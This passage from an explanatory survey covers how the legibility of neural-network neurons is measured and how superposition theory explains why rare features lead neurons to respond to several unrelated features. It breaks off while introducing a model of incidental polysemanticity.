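# Activation density, input distribution, and the legibility of neurons

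## What it means for a neuron to be legible, and how that is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, based on its weights and internal activity. A natural way to start is to pick one neuron, one of the simple units that make up the network's layers, and find out what makes it respond. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as curves at a particular angle in an image classifier or Python code in a language model. Often, though, a neuron responds to several things that have no visible connection with one another. The proportion of each kind differs from network to network, and researchers have traced it to the statistics of the training data, the activation function, normalization, the width of the layer and limits on how many neurons may fire at once. Comparing these influences requires agreed terms and a way to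 measure how understandable a neuron is, and the available measures do not all agree.

### What a neuron computes

Most of the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) treat each token separately: they expand its vector into many neurons, apply an activation function and project the result back down. In notation close to that of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the activation of one neuron on a token with vector h is

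a = σ(w · γ(h) + b)

Here γ normalizes the vector, w holds the neuron's input weights, and b is a bias that sets the neuron's firing threshold. The activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. The simplest common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged; GeLU is a smoothed version. The neuron therefore detects one direction in its input and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by a, to the residual stream.

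A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or uses, such as "text in German". A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated ones is polysemantic. The distinction is not sharp, since people can disagree about what counts as one feature.

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization, which adjusts an image until it excites the neuron strongly, produced recognizable eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The images showed no sign of a shared visual property, such as roundness or shine, that would make these a single feature. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to read because the weight between two of them can stand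 for many possible connections. If each neuron has five meanings, that one weight stands for 25.

Legibility is related to monosemanticity but easier to test. A neuron is legible if a short description predicts its activations well on a specified test and set of inputs. A monosemantic neuron can be illegible if it tracks a property that people have no word for. A polysemantic neuron can still be legible, at least in principle, if a short list covers what it responds to. For example, "cat faces, cat legs or the fronts of cars" is a decent description of neuron 4e:55, but a list of thirty items would be too long to count as a short description.

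### Why single neurons are worth looking at

A layer's activations form a space with one dimension per neuron, and a feature could lie along any direction in that space, so we need a reason to expect it to line up with a single neuron.

In a purely linear stretch of a network, individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. Suppose a vector u passes through a matrix A and then a matrix B, giving BAu. Pick any invertible matrix M, and replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹. The intermediate vector can change, since it is now MAu instead of Au, but the output is BM⁻¹MAu, which still equals BAu. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a non-privileged basis. Word embeddings and the residual stream are the usual examples.

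An elementwise activation function removes that freedom. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45°, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The only changes of coordinates that can be made before ReLU and undone after it without affecting the result are those that reorder the neurons or rescale them by positive factors, and neither mixes one neuron with another. The neuron coordinates are therefore a privileged basis, which means there is a reason for features to align with them, although they may not. It then makes sense to ask whether a neuron means something.

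In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, for small sets of coordinates that would account for its subject-verb agreement. The sets of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than the sets drawn from the MLP's output, even though only one linear map separates the two. The researchers suggest this is because only the activations have a privileged basis.

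### Polysemanticity and superposition

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is a hypothesis about why polysemanticity occurs. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Three features spread as evenly as possible in it are 120° apart, so reading one along its own direction also picks up minus half the value of each of the others, which is called interference. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature.

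However, a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features and two neurons. The feature directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45° to the neuron axes, so each neuron responds to both features. The features do not interfere, and rotating the axes by 45° recovers each one exactly. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, where no coordinate is strictly a neuron. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore does not measure superposition, and a change to the architecture could reduce their number without changing the amount of superposition.

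### Three quantities that go by the name of sparsity

Activation density and activation sparsity can both be read from a table with a row for every input, a column for every neuron, and a mark wherever the neuron is active on that input. A neuron's activation density is the fraction of cells in its column that are marked. Activation sparsity is high when few cells in a row are marked, meaning that few neurons are active on that input. Feature sparsity is how rarely a property occurs in the data, so it does not depend on the network and cannot be read from the table.

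Counting the marks by row or by column gives the same total, so the average density of a layer's neurons must equal the average share of neurons active per input. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. At most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each of the model's MLP layers can fire on a token, so the average density there is at most about 0.1%. An individual neuron's density can be far from this average, since the same eight neurons could fire on every token while the rest never fire.

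Density is also a poor guide to what a neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to ten unrelated features, each present in 0.1% of inputs, has a density of about 1%, the same as a neuron that responds to a single feature present in 1% of inputs. For GeLU neurons, density also depends on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active, because GeLU, unlike ReLU, almost never outputs exactly zero.

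There is good evidence that limiting how many neurons fire makes them more legible, but rarity of features in the data tends to make them less so. Rare features seldom occur together, so a neuron that represents two of them seldom confuses them, which encourages networks to use one neuron for several features. When Korznikov and colleagues limited how many neurons could fire, the neurons specialized. They scored 0.866 on a test of legibility where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

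### Looking at the strongest examples

The quickest test of a neuron's legibility is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and ask a person whether they see a pattern. Elhage and colleagues ran a blinded version of this test in their work on softmax linear units, and found that people could quickly form a clear hypothesis for about 35% of the neurons in standard transformers.

Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations leaves out everything it does at lower strength. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP layer using a few active units from a large dictionary. The two scored about equally well on the strongest activations, but the neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from across the whole range of activation. The pattern seen in the examples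 can also depend on which dataset they came from.

Top examples also leave out the inputs on which the neuron does not fire. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires for pets and a test set of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Both "pets" and "animals" fit every image that activates the neuron, so only the other images can distinguish the two descriptions. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that a description covers, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the description on which the neuron fires. "Animals" has perfect recall but a precision of one half, while "dogs" has perfect precision but a recall of two thirds. Someone who sees only top examples is measuring only recall.

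Checking one neuron thoroughly takes much more work. For the curve detectors in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues assembled seven lines of evidence, including synthetic curves at varying angles, rotated photographs, the weights leading into the neurons, and a hand-built replacement for them. Even then, they did not rule out that the neurons also respond to some other, rare stimulus. Nobody can do this by hand for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a language model.

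### Autointerpretation, and what a balanced test hides

In autointerpretation, a language model reads examples that activate a neuron and writes a short description, and then a model that sees only the description predicts the neuron's behaviour on held-out text. Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe the common versions in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. In detection, it judges only whether a passage activates the neuron, and in fuzzing, whether a highlighted token does. Korznikov and colleagues used a form of detection for the scores above. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and then classified 20 held-out examples, 10 of which activated the neuron.

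That even split is convenient, but in real text silent inputs usually far outnumber active ones. Suppose a description catches 90% of a neuron's firings and raises a false alarm on 5% of the inputs where the neuron is silent. For a neuron of density d, its precision is

0.9d / (0.9d + 0.05(1 − d))

The table applies this to 100,000 inputs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Density | Firings caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Score on a balanced test |
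|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% | 0.03 | 92.5% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 0.26 | 92.5% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% | 0.86 | 92.5% |

When the description predicts that the neuron will fire, it is right about 15% of the time for the neuron with 1% density and about 82% of the time for the neuron with 20% density. The balanced test gives both the same score. The top row roughly matches the average neuron in the Sparse Transformer.

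Balanced scores are still useful. An input that fits the description is 15 times likelier than average to activate the 1% neuron, but only about 4 times likelier for the 20% neuron, so precision alone would underrate descriptions of rare neurons. But a balanced score cannot distinguish a correct description of a rare neuron from one that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics for this by adding wrong inputs to a correct description until it covered twice as many inputs. For a neuron of density 1%, this halves the precision, while balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.995. At a density of 20%, balanced accuracy would fall to 0.875, a much more noticeable drop. F1, ordinary correlation and three other metrics passed both this test and its counterpart for descriptions that are too narrow. However, correlation failed when half of the test examples came from the neuron's strongest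 activations, a common way to save effort.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The descriptions were all in the top 0.6% by simulation score, but their average precision was 0.64 and their average recall 0.50. The simulation score was based on ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "2000 and 2001", the error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages, which rarely happens.

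Later studies found further weaknesses, mostly in work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separately trained networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active units from a large dictionary. These units are not neurons, but they are scored the same way. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but the ten units with the best detection scores on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another only about as much as chance would predict, so a mean over many units is more reliable evidence than a list of the most legible ones.

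Units with high scores can also behave oddly. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight SAE units with scores above 0.9 that never fired on new passages generated to resemble texts that activate them, although the way the passages began may explain three of these cases. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with part of their dictionary held at or near its random starting values still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

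Paulo and Belrose object to relying on written descriptions, because a person may recognize a pattern without being able to describe it. In their alternative, a judge sees four passages that activate a unit and one that does not, and has to find the intruder. People succeeded 65% of the time across 56 SAE units, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. The test removes one source of noise, but it measures something slightly different from legibility as defined above, because it doesn't require that a description exist.

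### Probes on one neuron

A probe works in the opposite direction. The researcher names a feature, labels a dataset for it and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the network's activations. If the classifier may use only one neuron, its success shows how well that neuron tracks the feature. Gurnee and colleagues did this for more than 100 features in seven language models. Precision and recall swap here because the neuron now predicts the feature, rather than the reverse. A neuron that fires on all the French text but also on much else has high recall and low precision, which suggests either that it is polysemantic or that it represents a broader feature. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower feature, such as French nouns.

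A probe's result depends on its negative examples. In a probe for politicians, a dataset of names labelled "politician" or "not" cannot separate a neuron for politicians from a neuron for anything political. If the negatives are random words instead, the probe cannot separate a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people in general. Probes also find only the features that someone thought to label. A neuron could pass a probe for French and also fire on other things absent from the dataset, which is one reason Gurnee and colleagues thought monosemanticity could not be shown conclusively.

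### The size of a circuit

A neuron can track a feature perfectly without the network using it. To test whether the network uses a neuron, Huang and colleagues gave the neuron the value it takes on a different input and checked whether the output changed to match. For example, if a "years" neuron helps complete "The year after 2023 is", giving it its value from a prompt with a different year should change the answer accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles their descriptions implied.

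Circuit size is a causal measure. A circuit is a small part of the network, made up of units and the connections between them, that accounts for the network's behaviour on some task. Arora and colleagues test a circuit by fixing every unit outside it at its average value. The share of the behaviour that survives is called faithfulness and is ideally 1. Fixing the circuit's own units instead gives completeness, which is ideally 0 because none of the behaviour should survive. If a few neurons are enough by both measures, the neuron basis is a reasonable basis for explaining that behaviour. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both. In the Sparse Transformer, Korznikov and colleagues found that 14 of 15 further prompts had circuits of at most 50 neurons that kept 95% of the probability of the predicted word, with a median of 12. The two results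 are not comparable, because the first covers a whole task and the second covers single prompts, and because Korznikov and colleagues set the neurons outside the circuit to zero instead of to their averages.

The size of a circuit depends partly on the search method. With an older method of assigning credit to units, Arora and colleagues needed more neurons than SAE units to reach the same faithfulness, but a better method closed the gap in the same network. A small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons are legible. The agreement benchmark uses four sentence templates, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". A neuron that fires for both plural subjects and chess openings would seem to respond only to plural subjects on this benchmark, because none of the sentences mentions chess.

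## Theory: why rare features lead neurons to share

When a layer has fewer neurons than there are useful features, training can leave some features out or put several on the same neurons, which causes some interference. Two theoretical papers from 2022 show which option gives the smaller error. Both study networks small enough to analyse in detail, with features that the researchers define themselves. In both, the answer depends heavily on how rare the features are.

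### Storing features in too few dimensions

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the input x is a list of N numbers, each representing one feature. A feature is present with probability p, in which case it takes a random value between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is 0. The features are independent, and the experimenter gives each one a weight I, its importance, which sets how much an error on that feature counts.

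The network squeezes the N features into a smaller number of dimensions, D, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i, and the same matrix reads the features back out. Training minimizes the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features.

Without the ReLU, the best network stores the D most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however rare the features are. The loss of this linear network behaves like

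Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first term shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The second, interference, grows as the features' directions overlap. In a linear network, the benefit of storing an extra feature never outweighs the interference it causes.

The ReLU removes some of this interference. Suppose only feature i is present, with value 1. The readout for another feature j then receives Wᵢ · Wⱼ, although the correct output is 0. If this overlap is negative, the ReLU turns it into 0, so there is no error. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, though it shrinks the real signals too. Most of the error therefore comes from inputs where two features are present together, which happens with probability only p² for independent features.

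Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest possible case, in which two features must fit into one number, h = x₁ − x₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present, because h is then 0 and both are read as absent. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always reading the second as 0 gives an error of p, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. (Guessing the second feature's average instead of 0 gives p(1 − p), which moves the break-even point to 1/3 if the shared code stays the same.) At p = 0.01, sharing has about a fiftieth of the error. A linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance at any p, so the benefit of rarity depends on the nonlinearity.

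Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks stored only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, with the directions forming a pentagon.

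They also drew a phase diagram for two features in one dimension, varying how rare both were and how important the second was relative to the first. The model either dropped the second feature, stored it in a dimension shared with the first, or gave it the dimension to itself, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The exact boundaries are somewhat uncertain, because the empirical diagram shows the result of training, which may not be the optimum, and the calculated version compares only three candidate arrangements. Shi and colleagues point to Tom McGrath's exact calculation for a version without a bias, which found another arrangement, in which two common and important features can have nearly equal positive weights, so the readout confuses them.

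### From shared dimensions to shared neurons

The hidden layer in this model has no activation function, so its coordinates are arbitrary and the results are about dimensions, not neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before. They trained 1,000 networks for each one shown and kept the one with the lowest loss.

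| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons do |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each neuron responds to one feature |
| 20–50% | The three most important features have a neuron each; the next three share two neurons |
| 15% | Two features have a neuron each; five share three neurons |
| 12% | One feature has its own neuron; six share four neurons |
| 5–8% | Eight features share all five neurons |
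| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form ten pairs. If every feature in the last row has a different pair, each neuron responds to four features. At p = 0.04, a neuron that fires for any of four features is active on about 15% of inputs, while the monosemantic neurons in the top row are active on half of inputs or more. In this model, neurons are therefore active less often and more polysemantic when features are rare.

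The model has a serious weakness, which Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Its task doesn't need the hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer has a bias, training pushes the neurons into the positive range, where ReLU has no effect. They therefore tried a task that does need it, outputting the absolute value of each feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network without sharing needs two neurons per feature. The experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features without sharing.

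The neurons were still monosemantic when each feature was present 30% of the time. At 10% a few were slightly polysemantic, at 3% a small number served many unimportant features, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. Sharing started at a lower p than in the storage task, but the two experiments also differ in size and in how quickly importance falls off, so neither gives a threshold that would apply to a real network. In both, the most important features are the last to share neurons as p falls.

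At intermediate levels of rarity, many neurons had one feature with a large weight and one or more others with small weights. The main feature causes nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations, while the others produce only weaker ones. This is one way a neuron could look monosemantic to someone who sees only its top examples.

### Capacity as a budget

These experiments show that sharing happens, but not what sets the threshold. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived one for a similar model. They measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, which they call its capacity:

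Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum covers all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the layer does not store has a capacity of 0. Two features in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, and five features in a pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities in a layer add up to at most D, the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity dimensionality.

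Training therefore has to divide a limited capacity among the features. If each added increment of capacity for a feature reduces the loss by less than the one before, the loss is lowest when capacity is spread until the last increment reduces the loss equally for every feature. Features then share dimensions. If each increment instead reduces the loss by more than the one before, the loss is lowest when capacity is concentrated, so each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

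To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues chose a task that they could solve exactly. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is a single number:

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has D neurons, each of which squares its input. The network's output is the sum of the neurons' outputs plus a bias, |Wx|² + b.

The error is the difference between the answer and the target. Write sᵢ for |Wᵢ|², the squared length of a feature's direction. Multiplying out |Wx|² gives two kinds of terms in the error. Each xᵢ² appears with the coefficient sᵢ − vᵢ, and for each pair of features the product xᵢxⱼ appears with the coefficient 2Wᵢ · Wⱼ. The best bias cancels the average. Because the features are independent, all these terms are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances. The variance of xᵢxⱼ is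 1. The variance of xᵢ² is k − 1, where k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴ for a feature with variance 1. The loss is therefore

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (sᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first term measures how badly the network captures the relationship between each feature and the target. The second measures interference, where products of two features affect the network's output but not the target. Kurtosis multiplies only the first term, so when kurtosis is high, neglecting a feature adds more error than letting it overlap with others.

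The next step is to bring in capacity. By its definition, the interference that feature i has with all the others adds up to sᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1), so the loss becomes

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (sᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ sᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)

For a given capacity, setting the derivative with respect to sᵢ to zero gives the best length:

sᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢCᵢ / (2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ)

Differentiating the loss with respect to Cᵢ then gives the value of a little more capacity, meaning the rate at which it reduces the loss:

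2(sᵢ/Cᵢ)² = 2[(k − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ)]²

Capacity appears on the right-hand side only in the denominator, multiplied by k − 3. If k is above 3, the value of extra capacity falls as a feature gets more of it, so features can share. If k is below 3, the value rises, so the D most important features get a whole dimension each and the rest get nothing. If k is exactly 3, the value is constant, so the most important features still get the capacity, though equally important ones could divide it in any way.

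For k above 3, let λ be the value of sᵢ/Cᵢ that all the sharing features have in common. The bracket above equals (k − 1)vᵢ/2 when a feature has no capacity and vᵢ when it has a whole dimension. A feature is therefore dropped if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1) and gets a whole dimension if its importance is above λ. In between, it shares, with

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3)

The size of λ follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to D.

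Suppose a model has one dimension for two features, with importances of 1 and 0.5. At k = 18, λ is about 1.34, and the features get capacities of 0.71 and 0.29. The loss is 1.73, compared with 4.25 if the model drops the second feature and gives the whole dimension to the first. At k = 1.8, the same shared weights would give a loss of 1.49, compared with only 0.2 if the model drops the second feature.

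### What the threshold means for rare features

A variable that is usually near zero and occasionally large, as a rare feature tends to be, has high kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability p and its values when present average zero, its kurtosis is 1/p times the kurtosis of those values. If those values are uniformly distributed between −a and a, the feature's kurtosis is 9/(5p).

| Probability that a feature is present | Kurtosis | Importance at which features share |
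|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | None |
| 0.6 | 3 | None, apart from ties |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.77λ to λ |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.12λ to λ |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.011λ to λ |

Sharing begins when p falls below 0.6, and the range of importance over which it happens widens quickly as p falls further. But λ depends on the other features and the size of the layer. Suppose six features compete for three dimensions at p = 0.1, and five of them are equally important. The sixth shares if it is between about 0.18 and 2.1 times as important as each of the others. If it is at least 2.5 times as important, it gets its own dimension however rare the features are.

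Rarity matters in this model because it raises kurtosis, and the cutoff of 0.6 depends on how a feature's values are distributed when it is present. Features that are always −1 or +1 when present have a kurtosis of 1/p, so they share only when p is below 1/3. Features whose values follow a bell curve when present have a kurtosis of 3/p, so they share whenever p is below 1. A feature that is never absent can also pass the kurtosis threshold if its values are occasionally extreme.

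The formulas also assume that every feature has a variance of 1, so a rarer feature has to take larger values when it appears. If a feature became rarer while its values stayed the same size, its importance in these units would fall too, and it could be dropped instead of sharing a neuron.

The result is also about dimensions, not individual neurons. The network's output depends on W only through |Wx|², which stays the same if the hidden layer is rotated, so a feature with a dimension to itself could still be spread across several neurons, like the rotated features described earlier. The evidence that common features line up with single neurons comes from the ReLU experiments of Elhage and colleagues.

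### How much the activation function and the task matter

Squaring is an unusual activation function, so Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with ReLU and GeLU. They compared all three on two tasks, with six features and either three or five dimensions. Their own task requires computation: the network has to output one number that depends on the squares of the features (or on their ReLU or GeLU). The other task, from Elhage and colleagues, requires compression, and the network has to reproduce every feature separately.

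On the computation task, all three functions gave phase diagrams of roughly the same shape. Capacity switched abruptly between zero and a whole dimension when features were common, but changed gradually, passing through partial capacity, when they were rare.

Changing the task made a more noticeable difference. On the compression task, capacity stayed near 1/2 over a large region, presumably because pairs of features were represented in opposite directions. Features also shared dimensions over a wider range of importance. With six features in three dimensions, even a feature orders of magnitude more important than the others could share a dimension, which did not happen with five dimensions or on the computation task.

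Opposite pairs are relatively easy to interpret, because the layer can be rotated so that one neuron represents exactly two features. On the computation task with squaring, all the sharing features overlap in one large group, so a neuron typically responds to many of them however the layer is rotated. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that architecture could affect the size of these groups, and therefore how polysemantic the neurons are. That seems plausible, but they did not test it in a realistic network.

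The comparison is also weaker evidence about activation functions than it may seem. On the computation task, the researchers changed the activation function in both the target and the network, so the two always matched. Replacing ReLU with GeLU in a language model changes only the network.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis of these groups. They proved that when a toy model uses all its capacity, each feature lies within a single eigenspace of WWᵀ, a set of directions that the matrix stretches by the same amount. Features in different eigenspaces do not interfere. The calculation works on any weight matrix, so researchers could look for separate groups in larger networks, but the proof that they must exist covers only the toy model.

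How much sharing helps can depend heavily on the output's activation function. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyses a compression model that raises each output to an odd power. Without sharing, a layer of D dimensions reduces the error by an amount proportional to pD, compared with always answering zero. With linear outputs, sharing does no better. With cubed outputs, sharing can increase the reduction to about pD³ if p is below 1/D³ and there are more than D³ features. For ten dimensions, that is roughly a hundredfold gain, up to constants that the proof leaves open. If features are always present and their values follow a bell curve, sharing improves the result by at most a constant factor.

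### Features that occur together

So far, every feature has been independent of the others, which is unrealistic for text or images. In the derivation above, the loss from an overlap between two features is proportional to the average of xᵢ²xⱼ², which equals 1 when the features are independent. If they never occur together, the average is 0 and the overlap adds no loss. If they always occur together but their values are otherwise independent, the average is 1/p, or 10 at p = 0.1. Other parts of the loss change too, but based on this term alone, features should share neurons most readily with features they rarely occur with.

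Experiments by Elhage and colleagues broadly fit this. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, and features that always did ended up perpendicular. When there was no room for perpendicular directions, features that occurred together lay side by side and sometimes merged into one direction that represented both.

In a larger test, they stored two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, where the features within a set always occurred together. The features in each set were close to perpendicular to one another. A researcher who looked only at inputs containing one set would see very little superposition, even though the layer as a whole had a lot.

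Overlap between correlated features can even help. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. The networks represented words that tend to appear together along directions where each word strengthened the other's signal, and ReLUs still prevented false positives. Interference, which is only noise when features are independent, carried some useful information about context.

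Correlation also makes the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares small classifiers trained from different random starting points. With uncorrelated inputs, the similarity between the arrangements in two networks averaged about 0.17, where 1 means identical. With inputs that were correlated throughout, it was between 0.80 and 0.92. If this carries over to larger networks, the combinations of features found in polysemantic neurons may be less arbitrary than they look.

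Capacity also does not distinguish between related and unrelated features that share dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues separate features that share only because they rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, from features that share because they are related, such as the days of the week. Capacity is below 1 in both cases, but only the first would normally count as polysemanticity.

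### Larger layers and equal features

The squaring model of Scherlis and colleagues predicts that equally important features with high kurtosis each get the same share of capacity, but this doesn't hold in general. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) returned to the ReLU compression model with 10,000 identical features, each present 0.5% of the time, so kurtosis was far above 3. In narrow layers, training stored some features well and dropped others almost completely. The smooth division of capacity therefore seems to be a property of the squaring model, while the broader finding that rare features share neurons still holds.

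As the layer became wider, it stored more features, until at a critical width it stored all of them. This width grows roughly as E log(N/E), where E is the average number of features present and N is the total number. It therefore depends only slightly on the total and much more on the number present at once. When some features were more common than others, the common ones were stored first and took up more space, and the layer had to be wider before it stored everything.

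Widening a layer does not necessarily reduce sharing. Guo and colleagues found more than one feature per dimension at every width they tested, with a peak around the critical width. At first, extra width mostly went towards features that narrower layers had dropped. They did not study individual neurons, since their hidden layer has no activation function, but their result suggests that moderate widening may not make neurons any more monosemantic.

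### Features that nobody has listed

In all of these models, the researcher decides what the features are. Applying the kurtosis threshold to a language model would require a list of its features, with the importance and kurtosis of each. Researchers can estimate features with sparse autoencoders, but an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's activity well without finding the features the network uses. In one theoretical analysis that Shi and colleagues review, the best possible autoencoder recovered the true features only when they were extremely sparse. A feature may also not be a single direction, since some quantities in language models vary along curves or take up several dimensions.

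One way around the problem is to start from a network whose neurons are already fairly legible. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 sparse neurons from their language model, so the compressed features came from text rather than from the experimenter.

### Computing instead of storing

MLP neurons in a language model compute new features as well as passing on old ones, and theory suggests that this leaves less room for sharing. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute whether both features in a given pair are present. A layer of width m can store a number of rare yes-or-no features that grows exponentially with m. But a network that can be set up to compute any chosen list of pairs can handle only about m²/log m pairs if its depth and numerical precision are fixed. A network specialized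 for one list may need less width.

Training may not find such solutions, and a low loss can wrongly suggest that it has. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 features. Its loss was lower than a network could achieve by computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the inputs into the target. This advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

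Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half of the features and ignored the others. When they penalized the fourth power of the error instead, it handled all 100. The fourth power penalizes large errors heavily, so making small errors on every feature gives a lower loss than ignoring some completely. Shi and colleagues report that each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested.

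This complicates the account in which rare features and too few neurons are enough to produce sharing. Features did share neurons in Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network under squared error, but that network had a ReLU on its output to filter out interference, and the network with 50 neurons had no such ReLU. This ReLU may explain the difference, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

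In deep networks, small errors in one layer can also build up over later layers. Shi and colleagues describe designs that avoid this, for example by alternating between layers that compute and layers that reduce the errors, but these designs don't show that training would arrive at the same solution.

It is also unclear how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from a shortage of neurons. Rotated features are another possible cause, and neurons can also come to share features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

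## Theory: how neurons come to be shared when there are enough of them

In the previous section's models, neurons are shared mostly because there are too few of them. If every feature can have its own neuron, the capacity and kurtosis results of Scherlis and colleagues no longer explain why features would overlap. Neurons can still end up responding to several features, because training starts from random weights and several solutions may fit the data equally well. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) call this *incidental polysemanticity* and built a small model to show how it happens.

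### A model with neurons to spare

Their model is close to the compression model of Elhage and colleagues, except that the number of neurons, m, is at least as large as the number of features, n:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh)

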